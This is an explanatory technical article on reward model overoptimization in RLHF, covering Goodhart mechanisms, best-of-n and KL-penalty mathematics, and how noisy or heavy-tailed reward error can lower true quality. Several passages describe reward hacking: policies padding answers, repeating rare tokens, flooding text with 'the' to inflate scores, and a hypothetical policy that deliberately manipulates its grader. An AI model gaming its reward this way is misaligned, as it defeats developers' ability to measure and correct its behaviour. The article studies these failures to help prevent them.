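# Which Goodhart mechanisms explain reward model overoptimization

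## Reward models, overoptimization and the four Goodhart mechanisms

Reward model overoptimization occurs when a language model in training keeps improving on an automatic measure of quality while its actual quality stalls or gets worse. It happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for turning a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. People cannot grade every response produced in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. The predictions are imperfect, and optimizing strongly for high scores exposes their errors.

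Reward model overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, which people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law does not explain why the measure fails. There are four candidate mechanisms, and which of them causes overoptimization is an empirical question. Three quantities help to state the question: the proxy reward U, which is the score from the reward model being optimized against; the gold reward V, which is the score that an experiment treats as the truth; and the error Z = U − V for the same response.

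### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairs. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a response into a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then links scores to choices. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

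P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points adds only 0.05 to the loss, and the same pair ranked wrongly by three points adds 3.05.

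This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers have to fix one before they compare reward models. The loss also covers only responses in the comparison data. The reward model also scores responses unlike any in that data, but training doesn't directly check those scores.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) does not change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution π. Researchers measure how far π is from the starting policy π₀ by the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y drawn from π. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

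OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization done. For example, if someone draws responses until one falls into a chosen set, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Drawing until a response is in the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.61 nats.

Best-of-n has its own formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

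The derivation replaces each response's score with its rank F, a fraction between 0 and 1 that is uniform under the starting policy. The largest of n uniform draws has density nF^(n−1), which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log F over winning draws. The average of log F for those draws is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, or d = 1.90, where d is the square root of the divergence, which many plots use as their horizontal axis. Further optimization soon takes many more samples, since n = 1,000 reaches only 5.9 nats and n = 60,000 about 10.

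The derivation ignores the chance of drawing the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, not the exact value earlier work had assumed. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If n = 100 and no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.00002 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long free-form answers, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

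Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The algorithm samples responses, scores them and shifts probability toward those that scored well, over many rounds. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Lambert describes this KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The penalty is largest for a policy that favours text the starting policy would rarely write. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has the closed form π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β). At β = 1, one extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7. At β = 0.1, the same point multiplies it by about 22,000, enough to make the policy regularly produce a very unlikely response if the reward model overrates it.

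### The gap and the decline

Observing overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many responses at many stages of optimization, and human judgments are too expensive for that, especially when the effects are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which were held back for validation, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They could then measure both U and V for any response at almost no cost. This set-up is less realistic than using human labellers, because the gold model always preferred the response it scored higher, whereas people are inconsistent and disagree with each other. It also leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what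 they want. Finally, the gold and proxy models may share errors, which would make the proxy look more reliable than it is.

Experiments of this kind produce two results that need explaining, and discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate them. The first, the proxy–gold gap, is that the chosen responses are worse than their proxy rewards suggest. The second, the gold decline, is that optimizing beyond some point makes the chosen responses worse.

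Suppose optimization raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 3. If the gold reward rises steadily from 0 to 1.5, the final gap between the two is 1.5. The proxy overstates the improvement, but stopping early would have lost some of the real gain. If the gold reward instead climbs to 1 and then falls to 0.4, the final gap is 2.6, and training past the peak lowered the gold reward by 0.6.

A mechanism can explain the gap between proxy and true reward without explaining a decline in true reward. Gao and colleagues argue that simple random noise explains only the gap, but they also observed a decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that an intermediate case is possible. Under certain error distributions, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward, making the gap unbounded, while its true utility ends up no better or worse than the starting policy's.

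### Four mechanisms

The usual classification comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands an earlier discussion by Garrabrant alone. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Their examples come mostly from public policy and measurement, so applying the classification to reward models takes some interpretation.

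Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest proxy value favours a high error as well as a high goal value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. For example, a reward model that saw few recipes in training might randomly score them a point too high or too low. Best-of-100 on a request for a recipe will then tend to return a good one that the reward model also overrates.

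In extremal Goodhart, a relation between proxy and goal that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. This can happen because the proxy is a simplification, just as a straight line fitted to points on a gentle curve becomes less accurate further from the data. The relation itself can also change, as when wind exceeds an instrument's design limits and the readings come out too low. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model scores length highly without limit. Optimization then makes answers longer than is useful. They suspected that failures of this type caused most of the decline they measured.

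Causal Goodhart occurs when the correlation between a proxy and the goal breaks once someone intervenes on the proxy. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the metric, but the students have learned no more than before. Length is again the standard example for reward models. Suppose that informative answers tend to be long, and that they are good because they are informative. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy responds with padding. Unlike in the extremal version, where more length improved answers up to a point, length itself never improves them here, so adding fifty words of filler even to an ordinary answer would raise U and leave V unchanged.

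Manheim and Garrabrant restrict causal Goodhart to interventions. They classify selecting among existing cases with a mistaken causal model as regressional or extremal. Under this strict definition, best-of-n cannot produce causal Goodhart, because it only picks from what the starting policy already writes. For example, the longest of a hundred sampled answers may well be one of the more informative, whereas reinforcement learning can make answers longer without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, for any feature that correlates with quality without causing it, and expect the effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. The looser definition suits reward models better, because the flaw is in the reward model regardless of the optimization method.

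Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the classic example, which may be apocryphal, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The RLHF counterpart would be a policy that detects that a model is grading it and writes passages designed to raise its score.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four mechanisms often occur together, and a single padded answer could fit more than one. In their account, an adversary does damage through the other three mechanisms, by making noise worse, pushing into extreme regions, or intervening on causes. "Adversarial" therefore describes who or what drives the failure, while the other labels describe the form it takes.

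### Extreme relative to what, and adversarial in what sense

Two of these definitions are ambiguous when applied to reward models. An "extreme" response may be one that the starting policy rarely writes, or one that it would in practice never write, and the difference determines which experiments count as evidence. If a kind of response has a probability of one in a million, it appears in only about one in 1,000 batches of 1,000 samples, so best-of-1,000 will almost never return it, however much the reward model overrates it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can write such a response every time, with a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the starting policy. So if gold reward falls under best-of-n with moderate n, the reward model must be failing on responses that the starting policy does produce, in the upper tail of the proxy reward. A fall that appears only under reinforcement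 learning is compatible with failures far outside that range.

Gao and colleagues identify extremal Goodhart with failures outside the reward model's training distribution, which can differ from the starting policy's distribution. In their experiment the two largely coincide, because the training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. If a developer instead trains a reward model on responses from other systems, even a common response from the starting policy may fall outside the training distribution.

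"Adversarial" has a weak and a strong sense. In research on image classifiers and other neural networks, an adversarial example is an input on which the network goes badly wrong, usually one found by a search procedure. Lambert describes a case that fits this weak sense, in which policies repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because an artefact of reward model training makes those tokens raise the score. Blind trial and error is enough to find such a weak point, so exploiting one is not evidence of the strong sense, in which a policy deliberately manipulates its grader. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for the strong sense. They did not expect to see it in their own experiments because they judged their GPT-3-series models too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their results might not extend to more capable models.

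### Why the attribution matters

The right fix depends on the mechanism. For random error, the natural response is to make the reward model more accurate, by using more comparisons, a larger model or an average of several models, while still picking the highest score. If the reward model fails at the extremes, it makes more sense to stop earlier, penalize distance from the starting policy, or collect new comparisons on the responses the policy now produces. Reliance on a spurious feature such as length may persist however much similar data is added, because the new comparisons carry the same correlation. The developer needs pairs that break it, such as a good short answer compared with a long empty one. If a search can find weak points in the reward model, the fix is to search for them first and train the reward model on the results. A policy that manipulates its grader on purpose is a harder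 problem, since it may adapt to each fix.

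## What random error in the reward model predicts

Random error in a reward model creates a gap between proxy and gold reward but, under the usual assumptions, does not make gold reward decline. The argument depends on the curve m(u). For a given prompt, m(u) is the average gold reward of the starting policy's responses whose proxy reward is u. If m(2) = 1, for example, responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 1.

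### Gold reward as an average of m(u)

Best-of-n treats two responses with the same proxy reward alike. It changes how often each score turns up among the chosen responses, but it has no preference among the responses that share a score. Any method with this property multiplies a response's starting probability by a weight w that depends only on its score, so that π(y) = π₀(y) · w(U(y)). As before, w is nF^(n−1) for best-of-n, with F the score's rank, and proportional to e^(U/β) for the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The expected gold reward is then

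E_π[V] = E_π₀[w(U) · V] = E_π₀[w(U) · m(U)] = E_π[m(U)].

The middle step groups responses by score. Responses in a group have the same weight, so only the group's average gold reward matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-n this way, along with a softer version that picks among the n samples at random while favouring high scores.

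Further optimization changes the weights but not m. Adding a 101st sample to a batch of 100 cannot lower the highest score, so if m never falls as u rises, the expected gold reward cannot fall either. The same holds for e^(U/β) weighting. As 1/β increases, the expected gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of m(U) and U under the current policy, which cannot be negative if m never falls. Under these methods, the expected gold reward can therefore decline only if m falls somewhere in the range of the selected scores.

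Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring few percent, where the true reward went down as the proxy went up. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. When the reversal covers the top 5% of responses, the selected response has a 23% chance of being in that region at n = 5 and a 92% chance at n = 50. From about n = 50, a softer selection rule tuned on the true reward gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

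They used one prompt to keep the scores comparable. The scores' zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, so a curve pooled over prompts can be misleading. Suppose the responses to one prompt have scores between 0 and 2 and gold rewards between 1 and 2, while the responses to another have scores between 2 and 4 and gold rewards between 0 and 1. Even if each prompt's curve rises throughout, the pooled curve will drop in the middle. That drop is harmless because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt.

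The argument applies to reinforcement learning only in the ideal case. The exact optimum of the penalized objective reweights responses by score alone, but a trained policy approximates that optimum and may favour some responses over others with the same score. If the favoured responses have lower gold reward than average for their score, gold reward can fall even though m rises everywhere. A decline under best-of-n is more informative because it shows that m falls for at least some prompts.

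### Independent error and the slope of m(u)

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart has V normally distributed and Z normal and independent of V. Measure both from their means, and consider the remainder V − kU for some constant k. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k[Var(V) + Var(Z)], which is zero when

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)).

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so with this k the remainder averages zero at every value of U. Hence m(u) = ku or, with the means put back,

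m(u) = E[V] + k(u − E[V] − E[Z]).

Gao and colleagues prove this identity. The slope k is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in quality. It is positive whenever the proxy carries any information, so gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly than the proxy does. Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline in gold reward required either a different noise distribution or another Goodhart mechanism. Dependence between V and Z changes the slope but does not necessarily make it negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when the two are jointly normal, optimizing the proxy still improves the goal as long as Var(V) exceeds Var(Z).

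Gao and colleagues extend the identity to independent error that need not be normal but stays within δ of its mean. The straight line is then an approximation, which improves at any fixed score as δ shrinks. It can fail when δ is large. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, mentions a proxy that equals a standard normal goal V plus or minus 10, with even odds. A proxy reward of −1 then almost certainly means V = 9 with an error of −10, because the alternative, V = −11, is about 500 million times less likely. By the same reasoning, a proxy reward of +1 almost certainly means V = −9. So m falls from 9 to −9 between those two scores, even though the error is bounded and independent of quality. Even here, best-of-n does not make the gold reward decline, because the winner soon comes from the cluster of scores around +10, and m rises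 within that cluster.

If the error is normal, m cannot fall at all, whatever the distribution of V. This follows from Tweedie's formula, which García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, derives for a set of lectures on statistics after selection. In the notation used here,

m(u) = u + Var(Z) · (d/du) log p(u),

where p is the density of proxy rewards among the starting policy's responses. The slope of this curve is Var(V | U = u)/Var(Z), and a variance is never negative. A gold decline under best-of-n therefore rules out independent normal error even if gold rewards are skewed, clumped or capped.

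The distribution of V does affect how the gap grows. With standard normal error, if V is normal with variance 1, then m(u) = u/2 and the gap is half the score at every score. If V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, m(u) approaches u − 1, so the gap levels off at 1. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with equal probability, then m(u) = σ(u − ½). This is 0.92 at a score of 3, so further optimization keeps raising the proxy but can add only about 0.08 to the expected gold reward. Noise alone can therefore make the gold reward level off, which counts as overoptimization, but cannot make it fall.

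### Best-of-n and exponential weighting with normal error

If V and Z are independent standard normal variables, then k = ½ and the proxy has variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so best-of-100 gives an average proxy reward of 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half of that, 1.77, is gold reward, and the other half is error. Selecting on the gold reward would have given an average gold reward of 2.51.

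| n | KL (nats) | d | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Each tenfold increase in sampling adds less reward than the one before, but gold reward never declines. Both columns are close to straight lines when plotted against d.

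Exponential weighting makes the lines exact. Let V have variance 1 and Z variance s, so the proxy is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + s. Multiplying a normal density by e^(λu), where λ = 1/β, shifts its mean by λ times its variance and leaves the variance alone. The average proxy reward becomes λ(1 + s), and the KL divergence is λ²(1 + s)/2. Since k = 1/(1 + s), the average gold reward is λ. Eliminating λ gives

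gold = √(2KL/(1 + s)) = d · √(2/(1 + s)),

proxy = √(2KL(1 + s)) = d · √(2(1 + s)).

With s = 1, the gold reward equals d and the proxy reward equals 2d, so at d = 2 a developer would see a score of 4 for responses worth 2. With a noisier reward model, s = 4, the same divergence gives a proxy reward of 6.3 and a gold reward of 1.3. The proxy reward is higher even though the responses are worse, because the added noise gives the optimizer more variation to select on. Gao and colleagues did find that proxy rewards grew roughly in proportion to d, and they use these slopes to interpret the coefficients of their fitted curves.

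The model also links optimization to the usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks two responses correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) relates this accuracy to the reward lost under best-of-n, assuming that gold rewards and noise are normally distributed. For two randomly drawn responses, the expected accuracy is ½ + arcsin(√k)/π, which is 75% when k = ½. At 65% accuracy, k ≈ 0.21, so gold reward rises by only about a fifth of a point for each point of proxy reward. In the exponential case, the gold reward is d√(2k), or 1.41d for a perfect reward model, d at 75% accuracy and 0.64d at 65%. If random error were the only problem, accuracy on ordinary pairs would be enough to predict the results of heavy optimization.

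### Correcting the score with Bayes' rule

Statisticians and decision analysts knew about this gap long before reward models existed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe how choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a calculation showing that when all options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with thirty.

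Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how good options usually are, and to rank the options by their posterior means. For a reward model, this means reporting m(U) instead of U. This removes the gap because, by the reweighting identity, E_π[V] = E_π[m(U)] for any selection that depends only on U. The average reported score of the chosen responses therefore equals their average gold reward. In the best-of-100 example, the corrected score is half the original and averages 1.77, the same as the average gold reward.

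Halving every score doesn't improve the responses, because the ranking stays the same and best-of-100 returns the same winner. In KL-penalized training, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stops earlier on the same line. The correction changes the choice only if it reorders the options, as it can when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose V has variance 1 and a response scores 3 on a topic where the error variance is 4. Its posterior mean is 3/5 = 0.6. A response that scores 2 on a topic with an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.6, so it should be chosen instead. In Demski and Garrabrant's example with errors of ±10, the correction nearly eliminates the noise. Selecting from 100 options by proxy score alone finds the best of the fifty or so with a positive error, which has an average V of 2.25, while ranking by posterior mean finds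 the best of all 100, which has an average V of 2.51.

Demski and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because one can "just use Bayes". They add that the calculation is often intractable, and that the result is reliable only if the prior and the error model describe the real situation. A wrong prior brings back the gap between estimated and true value. Someone who believes that V has variance 9 when it really has variance 1 will multiply scores by 0.9 instead of 0.5, and will estimate the value of best-of-100 responses at 3.19 when it is really 1.77. Assuming Var(Z) = 0.25 instead of 1 raises the estimate to 2.84. Both mistakes leave the average estimate over unselected responses at zero, so checking that average would not reveal them.

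Tweedie's formula removes the need to choose a prior, because we can estimate p(u) by scoring a large sample. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines this approach, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use by geneticists to correct the effect sizes of top-ranked gene variants. The formula still requires normal error of known variance, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of their spread is error. The estimate of p(u) is also least reliable at the highest scores, where samples are scarce and the correction matters most.

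### Error as a fixed function of the response

Once trained, a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Its errors are therefore a fixed function of the text, and averaging repeated scores from one model does not reduce them. Randomness enters earlier, through the labels, the choice of comparisons and the initial weights. Khalaf and colleagues, for instance, trained some of their proxies on preferences with 25% label noise and repeated each run with four random seeds.

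"Independent noise" therefore means that among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, the errors have the same distribution at every level of gold reward. An entirely systematic flaw can satisfy this assumption. For example, a reward model might add half a point for every exclamation mark, when exclamation marks are unrelated to quality in the sampled responses. For best-of-n, this bias acts just like random noise, and gold reward keeps rising if the resulting errors are roughly normal. But reinforcement learning can add exclamation marks to any answer, and this independence in the original samples doesn't limit how many it adds.

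The assumption is also less plausible at the very top of the scores for a single prompt, where m(u) is an average over only a handful of responses. Gao and colleagues list the responses that a small reward model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the top response was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. These gold rewards don't follow a smooth curve. The prediction that gold reward rises steadily applies only to the average over many prompts, and only if the errors of the top-scoring responses across those prompts still behave like the errors of ordinary responses.

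## When the error has heavy tails or depends on quality

If a reward model's error is normally distributed and independent of quality, gold reward cannot fall under best-of-n. But a real reward model's error may have heavy tails, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not negligible, and the model may overrate bad responses more than good ones. Either problem can make gold reward fall. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality can lower it only to the starting policy's average, while error that depends on quality can lower it further.

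### Large proxy gains at almost no KL divergence

A proxy reward U is heavy-tailed if P(U > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(at) · P(U > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal and exponential distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward whose KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

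The proof constructs such a policy. Set the starting policy's average proxy reward to zero, and pick a target c and a threshold t greater than c. Multiply the probability of every response scoring above t by the same factor, so that together these responses have probability c/t, and scale down all the others to compensate. The boosted responses score more than t on average, so they add more than (c/t) · t = c to the average proxy reward. The contribution of the rest goes to zero as t grows. The KL divergence is approximately

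(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

Because c/t is less than 1, the divergence is smaller than (c/t) · [−log P(U > t)]. When U has a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ at high scores. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. Responses above that threshold average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by 15. The divergence is 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is still 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Thinner tails require more divergence for the same gain. If P(U > t) = e^(−t), a gain of c requires about c nats however high the threshold is, and with a normal tail the required divergence grows with the threshold.

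Gold reward can hardly change at such a small divergence. If V is light-tailed, its average must approach the starting policy's as the divergence goes to zero. For normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gain is at most σ√(2 · KL). They prove that the gain cannot exceed KL/λ + λσ²/2 for any λ > 0, then choose the λ that minimizes this bound. At 0.0003 nats the limit is about 0.02 standard deviations, and by symmetry the same limit applies to losses. The policy behaves almost exactly as before, except that about one response in 100,000 has an enormous score.

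None of this requires error to be independent of quality. The argument also applies to language models, which generate a response token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. A token-by-token policy can produce any distribution over finished texts, and reweighting those texts by score alone adds no divergence beyond that between the score distributions.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the objective E[U] − β · KL has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training dynamics. *Catastrophic Goodhart* says it is more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case gold reward could still improve. It gives a more pessimistic account of training that holds the divergence fixed. If a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how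 extreme the exploit is, then once the proxy reward is large, it gains more by sacrificing quality to make the exploit more extreme than by exploiting less often.

A training run in the same paper shows roughly this pattern. A 1-billion-parameter model optimized a proxy reward, which was the score of an ordinary reward model, treated as the gold reward, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. At first the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its completions with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this. The run shows that the failure can happen in RLHF, but the experimenters added the heavy-tailed error themselves.

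A model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The theorem is still relevant if a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well up to very large values.

### Light-tailed, independent error

If V and Z are independent and both have light tails, the KL penalty works. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the optimal policy's gold reward then grows without bound as β approaches zero, provided that V has no upper limit.

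A short calculation shows why. The optimal policy's weight on each response splits into two factors:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(Z/β).

If the error Z is independent of the gold reward V, the factor e^(Z/β) has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The resulting distribution of gold reward is exactly what the developer would get by optimizing V directly with the same β. The policy also moves towards responses with high Z, which uses up KL divergence without raising gold reward. The cancellation requires the average of e^(Z/β) to be finite, and a heavy upper tail in Z makes it infinite for every β.

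### Keeping responses above a threshold

The same contrast appears in a simpler form of optimization, which keeps every response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. A response of quality v passes if its error exceeds t − v, so the average quality of the responses kept depends on how much more often good responses pass than bad ones.

If the error has the tail P(Z > x) = 1/x³, a response with a gold reward of 2 is (12/8)³ = 3.4 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as a response with a gold reward of −2. At a threshold of 100 the ratio is 1.13, and at 1,000 it is 1.01. As the threshold rises, the filter admits good and bad responses almost equally, and the survivors' average gold reward returns to E[V], the starting policy's average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for well-behaved heavy-tailed error, as long as the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of Z. With standard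 normal error, by contrast, the better response is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, and the ratio keeps growing. If V has no upper limit, the survivors' average gold reward then goes to infinity. The proof of this second result requires P(Z > t + 1)/P(Z > t) to go to zero, a somewhat stronger condition than light tails.

Exponential error is the borderline case, since the ratio settles at a constant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes this case for gold rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, the survivors' average gold reward increases and then stays exactly constant. It levels off at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, and at 0.58, barely above the starting average of 0.5, if the error averages 1.

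Best-of-n behaves similarly in simulations that accompany the theorems. The simulations drew V and Z independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of Z where possible, and tried n up to 65,536. With normal error, gold reward rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t error, it peaked at an n between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined; in the sixth, it peaked near the largest n tested. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is heavy enough to make its variance infinite, gold reward never rose noticeably above the starting average.

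Independent error can make gold reward decline if its tail is heavy enough, but it cannot push gold reward below the starting average. A better response needs less error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold, whatever the distribution of the error. The proof of the light-tailed theorem uses this fact, and the same argument applies to best-of-n and every other rule that weights responses by an increasing function of their score. If such a rule leaves gold reward below the starting average, error and quality must be dependent for at least some prompts.

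### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish degrees of failure by the correlation between proxy and gold reward among responses above the threshold. This correlation falls to about zero in weak Goodhart, making further selection useless, and becomes negative in strong Goodhart.

Independent power-law error is strong in this sense. Suppose the density of the error falls as x^(−3.5) and a response needs a proxy reward of at least 10 to pass. A response with a gold reward of 0 then needs an error of at least 10, and one with a gold reward of 1 needs at least 9. With this power law, errors above a minimum exceed it by two-thirds of that minimum on average. Among the responses that pass, those with a gold reward of 0 therefore have an average proxy reward of 16.7, while those with a gold reward of 1 average 16. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with this exponent, average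 gold reward rises, then drops sharply and ends at the value it had with no optimization.

They draw a practical rule from such cases. If the overall correlation between proxy and gold reward is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.9 that fraction is about 49%, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a warning about certain heavy-tailed errors, and the harm can start at a much smaller fraction. When gold reward also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, the correlation turned negative only at about the top one in four million. If gold reward had the heavier tail, the correlation approached 1 and the proxy worked very well at the extreme.

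*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* later redefined the terms by what happens to gold reward itself, and added a milder category.

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | Correlation goes to zero, but average gold reward goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation among top scores is near zero | Average gold reward stays below its maximum |
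| Strong | Correlation among top scores is negative | Average gold reward goes to its minimum |

Independent normal error counts as weak under the first scheme and benign under the second. Independent power-law error with bounded gold reward counts as strong under the first but only weak under the second, because gold reward returns to its average, not its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "strong" when the correlation is negative and further optimization lowers the expected goal. A claim that a reward model shows strong Goodhart therefore means little without a definition of "strong".

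### Error that depends on quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the decline Gao and colleagues measured occurred because the reward model's error depended on quality. Responses with high error may also have features that make them bad. The paper's own tests pointed to light-tailed rewards, and light-tailed error that was independent of quality would not have caused a decline. The paper does not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed error instead.

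An error that depends on quality is harmful only if high scores come to indicate bad responses. For example, a reward model that gives every response exactly half its gold reward has the error Z = −V/2, which depends completely on quality, but the model still ranks all responses perfectly.

The jointly normal case shows how limited some forms of dependence are. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of Z, and c now their covariance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* finds that the average gold reward of responses scoring above a high threshold t is approximately

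t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The fraction is Cov(V, U)/Var(U), which is also the slope of the conditional mean curve m(u). The slope is negative if c < −a, which the paper rules out by assuming a > b. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a slope of −0.25. But m(u) is still a straight line, so gold reward would fall from the first step of optimization rather than rise and then fall. The reward model in this example would also rank only about 38% of random pairs correctly, and a developer would notice that before using it.

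Rising and then falling requires a relationship that changes with the score. A second example in the paper has one. Gold reward follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, and the error is larger for worse responses. In one version, the error of a response of quality V exceeds x with probability e^(−V(x² − 1)) for x above 1. Half of the responses at V = 1 have an error above 1.3, while half of those at V = 0.01 have an error above 8.4. Here is what selection by proxy reward does:

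| Proxy reward above | Share of responses | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |

Moderate selection improves the responses because quality raises a response's score. Strict selection picks almost only worthless responses with huge errors, so average gold reward falls toward its minimum of 0. The paper also shows that thinner error tails in this family make gold reward fall faster as the threshold rises. The outcome therefore depends on how error is tied to quality as well as on how heavy the error's tail is.

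Checking the reward model for bias would not rule out such failures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of gold reward, so the reward model neither favours bad responses on average nor scores them less consistently. Only the thickness of the tail differs, with the error's density falling roughly as x^(−5) for the best responses (V = 0) and as x^(−4.1) at V = −9. This small difference determines which responses pass extreme thresholds, and their average gold reward goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

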